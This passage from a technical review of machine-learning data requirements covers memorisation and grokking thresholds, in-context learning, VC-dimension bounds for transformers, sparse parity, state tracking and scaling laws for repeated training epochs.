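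| Training examples | About 2,100 to 21,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| Accuracy used as the mark | 80% | Near 100% |
| Result | Larger models needed more examples | 4,000 examples at size 32, 3,000 at size 64 |

Huang and colleagues averaged 11 runs for each combination of model and dataset size, and all their models could memorise the training set. Their result is solid for a task with an exact rule, but they tested a narrow range of model sizes. Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range, but their enlarged starting parameters and weak weight decay are unusual. With these settings, a large model may fit many chance patterns in noisy data and have little pressure to drop them. Zhu and colleagues note that their result conflicts with ordinary scaling laws, in which a larger model reaches the same loss with less data.

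Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, help to explain how size could work in either direction. They trained small transformers on half of all the pairs in modular division. The smallest models learned neither the training pairs nor the rule. Medium-sized models generalised at once, even when they had ample room to memorise the training set. Larger models memorised first and generalised later. Song and Ye treat this as a race. For each model, they timed how long it took to learn the division rule and how long it took to memorise an equal quantity of random answers. The memorising time, in passes over the data, was approximately

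12.07 × e^(11.11 × f)

where f is the share of the model's storage capacity that the answers would fill. A dataset that fills 40% of the capacity takes about 1,030 passes to memorise. If a model four times larger trains on the same dataset, f falls to 10% and memorising takes only about 37 passes. Generalising also gets faster as the model grows, but by less, so memorising wins the race in large models. Whether a large model later moves on to the rule then depends on weight decay and the length of training, and these differed between the experiments of Zhu and Huang.

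More data can also remove the delay between memorising and generalising for models of every size. Song and Ye fitted formulas to smaller tables and used them to predict that no model would consistently memorise first once p exceeded about 168. At p = 197 and p = 199, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

Arbitrary material in the training data makes a rule harder to learn. When Huang and colleagues mixed a pure memorisation task into the addition data, accuracy on new sums stayed near zero until the model was about 1,570 times larger than the one that could learn addition from addition data alone. The extra material seems to have taken up capacity needed for addition, much as the unlearnable biographies took up capacity in the experiments on rare facts.

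### Below the threshold and above it

A model can generalise from fewer examples with help from another model that has already learned a related rule. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the pairs modulo 113, where it generalised. They then used it to teach a new model arithmetic modulo 107 through distillation, in which the new model learns partly from the correct answers and partly by imitating the teacher's output probabilities. From scratch, the new model failed on 20% of the pairs, or about 2,300, even after 30,000 training iterations. With the teacher, it generalised quickly from the same number of pairs. Zhu's model had generalised from scratch with a smaller share, 16%, of a larger table, so the failure at 20% is specific to this training set-up. Although the two tasks are almost identical, the result shows that the critical size depends on what prior learning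 the model can draw on as well as on the task, which matters for pretraining.

Above the threshold, a larger share of the pairs usually speeds up generalisation. Kataria trained 384 configurations of simple feed-forward networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using between 30% and 97% of the pairs. The number of steps before a network generalised scaled as the data fraction to the power −2.04, so doubling the data made generalisation about four times faster. Doubling the network's width made it only 1.2 times faster. The formula leaves 27% of the variation unexplained, and nobody has measured the exponent for transformers. The study also does not show where the threshold lies, because every dataset included at least 30% of the pairs.

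Beyond some point, more data can slow learning down. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers to compare two strings of five DNA letters by filling in a six-by-six table of alignment scores. An answer counted only if every entry was right. The models needed the fewest training updates to reach high accuracy on new strings when the dataset was of intermediate size, and needed more with the largest datasets. On three-digit multiplication, by contrast, more data made learning faster up to a point and then made little difference.

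To explain this, So and colleagues studied rows of binary cells that change according to a simple rule. In Rule 90, a cell's new state depends on whether its two neighbours differ. If all combinations of neighbours are equally common, neither neighbour alone helps predict the new state. In a small sample, however, some combinations appear more often by chance, so one neighbour becomes slightly informative. A model can learn this correlation early and build on it, but the correlation weakens as the sample grows. When the researchers added such imbalances to the training data, the models generalised faster on balanced test data.

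Chance patterns thus reduced the number of updates needed to learn in this experiment, whereas in the theory of long-range correlations they only hide what the model has to find. This result applies only to datasets already large enough for generalisation, and it is not evidence that a smaller dataset leads to a more accurate final model.

### How many tasks a model needs before it can solve new ones

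A language model can also learn from its prompt. Given a few worked examples of a task, it often continues correctly without any change to its parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, also has a threshold. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measures it by the number of pretraining tasks, rather than by the number of pairs, as in the experiments on addition.

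Each of their tasks was a hidden list of eight weights. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a target, which was the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. To predict the next target, the transformer had to work out the weights from the earlier examples. The researchers varied the number of tasks in the training data while keeping the total at 128 million sequences. They compared the transformer with two ideal methods. One is to assume the hidden weights are among those in the training data and find the best match. The other, ridge regression, is to estimate the weights from the prompt, which works for any task.

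With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the matching method, doing very well on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression, even though the matching method would have given a lower training loss. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more sequences from the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the matching method. Between about a thousand tasks and the threshold, this extra training also made it worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, it made the transformer better at them.

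Below the threshold, a smaller transformer learned in the reverse order of grokking, first moving towards the general method and later drifting back to its memorised tasks. Stopping training early would help such a model, but in a grokking experiment it would prevent the model from learning the rule. The smaller transformer's threshold was only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or lengthening its internal vectors raised it. As in Zhu's experiment, a larger model needed more variety to generalise, although vector length did not affect the threshold in the main model. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

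The number of tasks needed to generalise grew moderately with their complexity. The threshold was around 16,000 tasks with 8 weights per task, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, so it roughly doubled when the number of weights doubled. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the transformer needed examples from only a tiny part of it.

By analogy, more hours of heart recordings from the same few patients could make a model better on those patients and worse on new ones. This is a conjecture, because these experiments used only artificial regression problems. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to divide a collection of text into tasks and count them.

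### When the data exceed the model's capacity

Memorisation can also end because the model runs out of capacity. Morris and colleagues put the limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision does not hold training data.

The figure varies between studies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it alongside Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter and takes 2 to 4 bits as the likely range. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter in their small transformers, counting only the answers to four-token questions. Measured capacity depends on the training method and on what the researchers count as stored.

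On real text, the held-out loss of Morris's models rose as the amount of training data approached their capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. The loss began to fall at around 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, or 6.4 million tokens, depending on the size of the model. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to store what the examples have in common, and that these shared patterns also help it predict new text.

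A rough calculation shows how large a dataset must be before memorising gives way to generalising. If text carries 3 nats (4.3 bits) per token, it fills a transformer's capacity to memorise at about 0.8 tokens per parameter. A million tokens would therefore fill a model with only about 1.2 million parameters.

As a dataset grows beyond a model's capacity, it becomes harder to detect whether the model was trained on a particular example. Morris and colleagues tested this by using a model's loss to judge whether a text had been in its training data. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score was 0.96 after training on about 19 million examples and 0.55 after about 171 million, where 0.5 means guessing. Smaller models trained on large datasets completed unseen texts word for word about as often as training texts, so a perfect completion was no longer a sign of memorisation.

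Morris and colleagues use the word grokking for the turn to generalisation at full capacity, but the models in the arithmetic experiments were far from full. The answers to Zhu's 2,000 training sums contain about 13,600 bits. The network had roughly 200,000 parameters, so the answers would fill between 2% and 9% of its capacity, depending on the estimate of bits per parameter. Its switch to the rule must have had another cause, such as the one Varma and colleagues describe, that the rule needs smaller weights than memorising does.

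A model can also learn from real text well before it reaches its storage capacity. The Transformer-XL model that did well on the Penn Treebank had 24 million parameters, enough to store about 86 million bits. At its test loss of 4.00 nats per word, the 929,000 training words amount to about 5.4 million bits, or 6% of that capacity. This result probably differs from Morris's text experiments partly because the Penn Treebank model was heavily regularised. Morris and colleagues wanted to fill their models. In their random-token experiments, which they repeated with text, each run lasted a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so a set of 100,000 sequences would pass through the model about 20,000 times.

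## Upper and lower bounds from learning theory

The data requirements in the previous sections come mostly from experiments on particular tasks, while learning theory derives such requirements by proof. An upper bound is a number of examples large enough for every task a class of models can represent, and a lower bound is a number too small for at least one of those tasks. For transformers of ordinary size, the general bounds are in the billions of examples. Bounds that account for a rule's simplicity are lower, although some simple-looking rules still require many examples to learn.

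### VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class of models, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a heart monitor that sounds an alarm whenever the heart rate exceeds a limit chosen by the designer has a VC dimension of 1. For a single reading of 80 beats per minute, one limit gives an alarm and another doesn't, so both labels are possible. For two different readings, such as 80 and 120, no limit gives an alarm at the lower reading but not at the higher one. A monitor that sounds below a lower limit or above an upper limit has a VC dimension of 2. It can label 80 and 120 in all four ways, but for three different readings, such as 80, 100 and 120, it cannot sound at the middle one alone.

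If a class can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, the correct labels of 500 of them reveal nothing about the other 500, because some model in the class fits any combination. This gives the lower bound. In the other direction, once the examples far outnumber the VC dimension, a bad model is unlikely to fit them all by luck. To keep the error rate on new examples below ε with high probability, a learner needs at most about

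VC dimension × log(1/ε) / ε

examples, leaving out constants. The guarantee covers every true rule in the class and every learner that fits the training set perfectly, even one that picks the worst model that fits.

### The bound for transformers

The formula from the opening section, L × N × log(T × N) for depth L, N parameters and inputs of T tokens, is an upper bound on the VC dimension. Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound that, apart from constants, differs only in having T × N / L inside the logarithm. Input length has little effect on the bounds because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. With 124 million parameters, lengthening the input from 1,000 tokens to a million raises the upper bound by only 27%.

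The theorem applies to a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring token, or averages the tokens that tie for the highest score. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. The best known bound for softmax transformers grows as a power of T. The theorem also allows parameters with unlimited precision.

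The proof of the upper bound limits how many ways a class of transformers can label n inputs, since a class that can label them in every way must produce 2ⁿ patterns. As the parameters of a hard-attention transformer change, its output can change abruptly when a feed-forward unit turns on or off, or when a different token wins an attention comparison. Each layer has at most about n × T × N switches between on and off. It also has at most about n × N × T³ attention comparisons, because each of up to N heads compares about T² pairs of tokens at each of T positions. Between switches, the output is a polynomial in the parameters, and a classical theorem limits how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can take. Over all L layers, the number of label patterns is at most about (T × N × n) raised to a power proportional to L × N. For this to reach 2ⁿ, n can't be much larger than L × N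 × log(T × N). The T³ has little effect on this bound because it appears inside the logarithm.

For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues designed inputs that contain a lookup table. With 1,024 tokens, the table can hold all 512 patterns of nine yes-or-no labels. One attention step fetches one row, so a single stored address sets nine labels. Each group of inputs has its own list of L addresses, stored in the digits of a few parameters, and each layer reads the next address on the list.

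The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, 124 million parameters and inputs of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring constants, the formula gives

12 × 124 million × log(1,024 × 124 million) ≈ 38 billion

labelled sequences, or about 39 trillion tokens, and the guarantee for 10% error needs more than ten times as many. OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, contains fewer than nine million sequences of that length.

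### Why real models need fewer examples

The 38 billion figure is not a minimum for natural data, where one example usually provides information about others. The number of examples needed can be far smaller than the formula gives. The one-layer network trained on modular addition in the previous section had about 200,000 parameters and learned the rule from 2,000 sums. For a network of that size, the formula gives more than 2.5 million, about 200 times the number of possible sums.

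Limited precision also lowers the bound. If each of a model's N parameters has 16 bits, there are at most 2^(16 × N) different models, and they can't label more than 16 × N inputs in every possible way. For 124 million parameters, this caps the VC dimension at about 2 billion. Trained models probably hold less. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the same model could memorise about 450 million yes-or-no labels.

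Finally, gradient descent favours some models that fit the training data over others, so it need not end up with the worst one. When combined with weight decay, for example, it favours models with small parameters.

### Rules with short programs

A bound can be lower if it accounts for how simple the true rule is. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) derived such a bound in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* for rules that have a short program in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can all run on a transformer. C-RASP programs count tokens, compare the counts and combine the results with logical operations such as "and" and "not". For example, a program with seven operations can check whether brackets balance. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, and accepts the sequence if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and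 the totals are equal at the end.

The bound applies to an idealised learner that sets its parameters at random, checks whether the model fits the training set, and starts again if it doesn't. Suppose a fraction p of all parameter settings computes the true rule. A setting with an error rate above ε fits n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Once this probability is well below p, most of the settings that fit have an error rate of at most ε, so the learner needs about log(1/p)/ε examples.

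For a simple rule, p is larger than one might expect. A transformer with internal vectors about 20 numbers long can run the bracket program. A wider transformer, meaning one with longer internal vectors, can also run it if some of its parameters have the right values and those that would interfere are zero. The rest can take any value. The number of parameters that matter grows as L × d, where d is the width, while the total number grows as L × d². The learner therefore needs a number of examples proportional to L × d/ε, compared with L × d²/ε from a bound that counts all possible models.

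For 12 layers, a width of 768 and an error of 1%, these expressions give about 920,000 and 710 million examples. But the constants are large, and with 16-bit parameters the full formula for the bracket program gives at least 700 million sequences, compared with about 47 billion from counting all models. The rule's simplicity lowers the requirement by a factor of up to 67, but the result is still much too high to guide data collection.

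The random search would also take impossibly long on a real network. It is useful as a rough model of gradient descent, which may also tend to find solutions that many parameter settings share. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, tested the theory's main prediction with ordinary gradient training. One task was to detect whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared in a string, and another was to list the letters that had followed the current letter earlier in the string. In these tests, models needed more examples to learn a rule when expressing it required a larger transformer. The size of the model being trained had relatively little effect, whereas in the VC formula the data requirement depends entirely on the model. The paper's bounds can't yet give realistic numbers for specific tasks because they contain large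 constants that depend on numerical precision.

### Rules that depend on a few tokens

Another kind of bound depends on the size of the parameters instead of their number. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) proved that for transformers with small parameters, the number of examples needed grows only as the logarithm of the input length. They also showed that attention with small parameters can pick out a few relevant tokens from a long input. These results suggest that a transformer can learn a rule about a few tokens from a small dataset, even if the inputs are long. The bound is less useful for deep models, because it can grow exponentially with depth unless the parameters are very small.

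To test the prediction, the team chose three hidden positions in a string of random bits and labelled the string 1 if all three bits were 1. The number of examples a transformer needed rose more slowly than the length of the string. With 400 bits, a transformer overfitted on 100 examples but learned the rule from 200. There are about 10.6 million ways to choose three positions out of 400. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so any method needs at least 24 examples to identify the positions reliably, and the transformer needed less than ten times that number.

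### Sparse parity

The task becomes much harder if the label shows whether an odd number of the three hidden bits are 1, a problem called sparse parity. The number of possible rules is the same as before, and in principle about k × log T examples are enough to find k hidden bits among T. But a learner that has found two of the three positions still predicts no better than chance. No single bit is correlated with the label, so the argument about long-range patterns, which relies on correlations between pairs of tokens, doesn't apply.

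Gradient descent learns from averages over the data, and methods that do this need roughly T^k steps to find k hidden bits among T. With three hidden bits among 50, 15 bits of information are enough to distinguish the 19,600 possible rules, but T^k is 125,000. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that neural networks come close to this limit. They trained several kinds, including a simplified transformer, on strings of up to 30 bits with up to four hidden ones. Every kind could find the hidden bits within 100,000 steps, though not in every run, and the transformer needed at least 16 examples per step. The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly, although the parameters had been moving towards the solution all along.

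The gradient differs slightly between hidden and irrelevant positions from the start of training. For one simple type of unit, the difference is about T^(−(k−1)/2), where T is the total number of bits and k is the number of hidden bits, so it takes about T^(k−1) examples to distinguish it from sampling noise. With 50 bits, this is about 2,500 examples for three hidden bits and 125,000 for four.

Most of these runs used new examples at every step, so a long search also needed a lot of data. When Barak and colleagues trained networks with weight decay on a much smaller set of examples, used repeatedly, the networks memorised the set first and learned the rule later, as in grokking. Extra computation can therefore replace some of the data.

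The theoretical bounds for transformers are still loose. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) proved that a one-layer transformer can find two hidden bits in a string of T bits in a single gradient step if it has somewhat more than T⁴ examples. For 512 bits, T⁴ is 69 billion. In their experiments, on strings of up to 512 bits, the models learned reliably from only 40,000 examples when their position vectors were long enough. Han and Ghoshdastidar think the bound could be much lower.

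Nobody knows how often natural data contain patterns like parity. A check digit at the end of an account number is one such pattern, because no single digit helps predict it. But most words in a sentence give at least a weak clue about the next word.

### Inputs longer than the training examples

All the bounds so far assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data and have similar lengths. A model that has to handle longer inputs needs training examples long enough to show the whole rule. Suppose the rule accepts any string with at least 2²⁰ (about a million) copies of the letter a. On strings shorter than 2²⁰ letters, this rule gives the same answers as one that rejects everything, so a model can't learn the difference from such strings, even with a million of them.

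*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of this kind to study perfect generalisation to every length. For transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision, the necessary training strings can be exponentially long in the size of the model, and exponential length is always enough. For transformers that don't round inside attention, there is no computable bound on the necessary length, even with two layers. These transformers can run any C-RASP program, and the proof uses a program that accepts only strings whose token counts solve a given equation in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether a solution exists, so no algorithm can calculate how long the training strings must be to distinguish this program from one that rejects everything.

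These results concern the length of the examples, and the number of examples needed might still be moderate. In practice, models also often generalise partially, such as from strings of 50 tokens to strings of 150. But more examples don't make up for short ones. Nogueira and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained to add 15-digit numbers failed on 20-digit numbers, whether the models had 50 million or 3 billion parameters. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit numbers, and beyond a certain dataset size, more examples made little difference.

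Henry and colleagues calculated how the length and number of examples trade off. One task is to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, so a dataset of such strings would almost never include one that does. In a string of 75 letters, the chance is about 92%. A modest increase in length can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Once most strings show the relevant behaviour, further length adds little. In the experiments, for a fixed number of training tokens, fewer but longer strings could give much better accuracy on new strings five times as long. Cutting a few long recordings into windows shorter than the pattern of interest therefore risks losing that pattern.

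### Keeping track of a changing state

Transformers can need a lot of data for some tasks even when the training and test inputs have the same lengths. One such task is state tracking, which means keeping track of something that changes, such as an account balance or the positions of chess pieces, as new information arrives. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) studied state tracking in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* by training models to add long lists of numbers modulo a fixed number. With modulus 2, the answer shows whether the list contains an odd number of ones.

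The researchers compared a six-layer transformer with two recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a single state vector. One was an LSTM, and the other was a dense state-space model, which updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the current token. For each model, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly. The table shows the results for modulus 2 with sequences of mixed lengths. The training data included either the final answer alone or the intermediate totals as well.

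| Model | Answers in the training data | Up to 5 tokens | Up to 10 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Final answer only | 37 | 549 | Not learned |
| Transformer | Running total at each token | 27 | 313 | 2,000 |
| Transformer | All totals, after the whole input | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| LSTM | Final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| LSTM | Running total at each token | 4 | 4 | 2 |
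| Dense state-space model | Final answer only | 6 | 27 | 38 |
| Dense state-space model | Running total at each token | 3 | 2 | 2 |

There are only 60 strings of two to five bits, so the transformer needed more than half of them to learn the shortest version from final answers. The smallest sample sizes for the recurrent networks understate what they typically need, because they come from the best of 15 runs. But the gap between the transformer and the recurrent networks widens on harder versions. The transformer needed about 2 million examples and the LSTM needed 80 for the version with modulus 5, lists of up to 20 numbers and a running total at each token.

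Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the gap to the way each network handles the past. A recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into its state vector, which encourages it to learn one update and apply it at every step. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it can learn a separate method for each length. To check this, they trained one model on all lengths up to 10 and compared the number of examples it needed with the total needed by separate models, one for each length. With modulus 5 and the totals written after the input, a single transformer needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate ones combined, because learning one length interfered with learning the others. When the recurrent networks trained on final answers or running totals, a single network needed far fewer examples than the separate ones combined. The convolutional networks in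 the grammar experiments had a similar advantage from using the same filter at every position.

Intermediate totals helped the transformer greatly. It could not learn lists of up to 20 bits from final answers alone. Intermediate steps do not help this much on every task. Yang, Srebro and Li proved that in the worst case, a transformer needs about as many examples as their general formula gives, even if the training data show every intermediate step. The steps in their proof depend on the input but not on the unknown rule, so they give no information about the answer, whereas each step in a running total is a direct example of the rule.

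The experiments used artificial tasks, a few architectures and at most 250,000 training steps per run, so the exact ratios may not carry over to real data. The recurrent networks also lost their advantage when they had to write all the totals after reading the input, probably because they had to recall the whole list from one state vector.

On tasks that mainly require recall, transformers need less data. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 tokens from about one hundredth of the examples that the best state-space models needed, and LSTMs failed to learn the task. In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (2025), Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues proved that for some functions, the number of examples a transformer needs hardly grows with the length of the input. With a small dataset, a recurrent network is therefore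 worth trying first if the task is to track a running total or another changing state, and a transformer if the task is to find and reuse particular earlier tokens.

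## What repeating a small dataset can and cannot replace

Bounds in learning theory depend on the number of independent examples. Someone with a small dataset often can't collect more examples, but can train on the same ones repeatedly. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, and U, the number of unique tokens, is the number of tokens in one epoch. The first few repeats help nearly as much as new data. Later repeats help less and less, and eventually make the model worse unless the training method limits memorisation.

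### What another epoch adds

Gradient descent changes the parameters only slightly at each step, so one epoch over a small dataset ends long before the model has learned what it could from the data. A model also has to learn some patterns before it can learn others. In the grammar experiments, a network had to group synonyms before it could detect longer-range patterns, and it can learn both from the same sentences.

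Repeating the data helps less each time because, as the model gets better at predicting its training text, more of its remaining errors come from quirks of those particular examples. Correcting those errors doesn't help it predict new text.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured this decay with more than 400 transformers. They expressed the value of repeated data as an equivalent amount of fresh data, D′. If R is the number of epochs after the first,

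D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the fitted value was about 15. For a dataset of 100 million tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 4 | 400 million | 372 million |
| 16 | 1.6 billion | 1.05 billion |
| 64 | 6.4 billion | 1.58 billion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6 billion |

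The common advice that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh data comes from the result in the second row. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

This formula implies that training for more epochs never increases the loss. In the experiments, however, the held-out loss of some models, such as those trained for 44 epochs, began to rise during training. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that the formula doesn't account for this rise and badly underestimated the loss of those models. They expected that suitable regularisation could prevent it.

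### Fixed data and plentiful computation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They fixed the dataset at 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, ordinary training got the held-out loss no lower than 3.75 nats. Too many epochs or too many parameters raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each.

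They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models, over 30 times the usual value. With these settings, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. Strong weight decay probably helps for the reason that Varma and colleagues gave for grokking: it makes memorisation expensive. A larger model has more room to memorise and needs a stronger penalty. Theory for simpler regression models also predicts that error keeps falling with size if the penalty is well tuned.

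The formula implies that no single model trained this way would get below 3.43 nats, however large. Kim and colleagues got below this limit with an ensemble. They trained several models on the same data with different random starting points and data orders, then averaged the models' scores for each possible next token. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough.

Earlier theory by Allen-Zhu and Li offers one possible explanation for why ensembles help. Data often contain several clues, each enough for most predictions. For example, a score, a player's name or a verb might each identify a passage as a football report. A single network tends to learn to rely on one clue, while separately trained networks learn different ones, so averaging their predictions combines the clues. The ensemble worked best when its members trained for twice as many epochs as the best single model,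 with half the weight decay, even though this made each member more overfitted.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, so the researchers distilled it into a new 300-million-parameter model. They trained the new model on a mixture of text generated by the ensemble and the 200 million real tokens. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size. Even when the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model, a student of the same size outperformed it. The theory explains this as a hidden form of ensembling, because the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start.

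| Method | Loss in nats | Measured or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight decay, best size and epochs | 3.75 | Measured |
| One 300-million-parameter model, strong weight decay | 3.57 | Measured |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | Measured |
| One 300-million-parameter model distilled from those eight | 3.36 | Measured |
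| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as data by calculating how many tokens ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. Strong weight decay alone matched ordinary training on 2.29 times as much data, and all the methods together matched it on 5.17 times as much. Both figures rely on extrapolating to unlimited size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much data. The gains were similar at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest they would persist on larger datasets.

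By a rough count, training those five models took 10,000 times as many operations as training a model sized by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter for one epoch on the same tokens. That much computation is excessive for a large corpus but manageable for a small one. Not all of the methods help a model that has already had general pretraining. When the team continued training such a model on mathematical text, repetition and ensembles helped, but stronger weight decay did not.

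### Formulas that include overfitting

Several papers from 2026 replace the effective-data formula with one in which repetition can do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, keep the 2022 scaling law, count repeated tokens in it as if they were new, and add a penalty:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. The constant P depends on the training method. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007.

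The next table applies the formula, with the paper's constants, to a model with 250 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens. The data term and the penalty are for a weight decay of 0.1.

| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Predicted loss, weight decay 0.1 | Predicted loss, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 0 | 4.39 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.17 | 3.71 | 3.61 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
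| 16 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 3.94 | 3.42 |

With ordinary weight decay, the predicted loss is lowest at about six epochs, and sixteen epochs give a higher loss than four. With strong weight decay, it is lowest at about twelve. A version of the formula with three more constants fits the experiments better, and in that version each extra epoch does more damage than the one before.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found nearly the same penalty with a different method. They paired every run on repeated data with a run of the same length on fresh data and measured the difference in loss. Across models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, the difference depended almost entirely on R × N / U, the quantity in the simpler penalty, and was roughly proportional to it. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the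 same data. Effective-data formulas cannot describe these runs, because the lowest value they can assign to a repeated token is zero.

The value of a repeated token is the number of fresh tokens that would bring the same improvement. In the second epoch, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. In runs that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of the repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. A small model with a long training run therefore tolerates more repetition.

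The SoftQ formula of Xu and colleagues, which fitted their repeated-data experiments better than the 2022 law, has no term for epochs at all:

L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The formula describes the best loss a model of size N can reach on U unique tokens once the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay are tuned. The constant ρ sets how sharply the limiting factor changes from model size to data. The formula also fitted the losses Kim's team had published, with a typical error of 0.008 nats, compared with 0.040 for the 2022 law. Its fitted irreducible loss is only 0.306 nats, far below other estimates for web text, so the formula describes the range between 100 million and 400 million tokens but poorly predicts what unlimited data would achieve.

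SoftQ predicts what a dataset can yield with careful tuning, while the penalty formulas predict the results of one fixed training method. The penalty formulas are therefore more useful to someone who can't do that tuning.

### How many epochs pay

These studies agree that a larger model needs fewer epochs when the dataset stays the same. The best number itself varies widely.

| Study | Unique tokens | Parameters | Epochs with the lowest loss |
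|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, strong weight decay | 200 million | 150 million and 300 million | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues, strong weight decay | 200 million | 600 million and 1.4 billion | 8 |
| Chai and Xiong, no weight decay | 1 billion | 127 million | 15 |
| Chai and Xiong, no weight decay | 1 billion | 2 billion | 4 |

When Chai and Xiong instead gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed close to four for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the apparent conflict in earlier work over whether repetition hurts large models more arises because some studies grew the dataset with the model and others did not.

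The best number of epochs is different again for specialised text. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) repeated 100 million tokens from one specialised source at a time and mixed in general web text, which made up a fifth of all training tokens. Models with 80 million parameters did best with 8 epochs on mathematical and scientific text and 24 on text derived from Wikipedia. The rule that Chai and Xiong fitted to web text gives about five epochs for the same ratio of data to parameters. Such a rule can evidently be off by a factor of several when applied to another kind of text and another training method.

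Reusing the best number of epochs from a small model can make a larger model much worse. Models with 520 million parameters did best with 8 epochs on biomedical papers and 12 on court decisions. Using the best numbers for 80-million-parameter models instead would have raised the loss by 0.85 and 2.49 nats, respectively. Wang and Kanamori propose a search that takes less compute than trying every option at full size. They train models of three small sizes with each number of epochs, extrapolate the trends to the large model, and train it with only the three most promising numbers. In their tests at 200 million and 520 million parameters, this shortlist always included the best of the seven options they had originally planned to compare.

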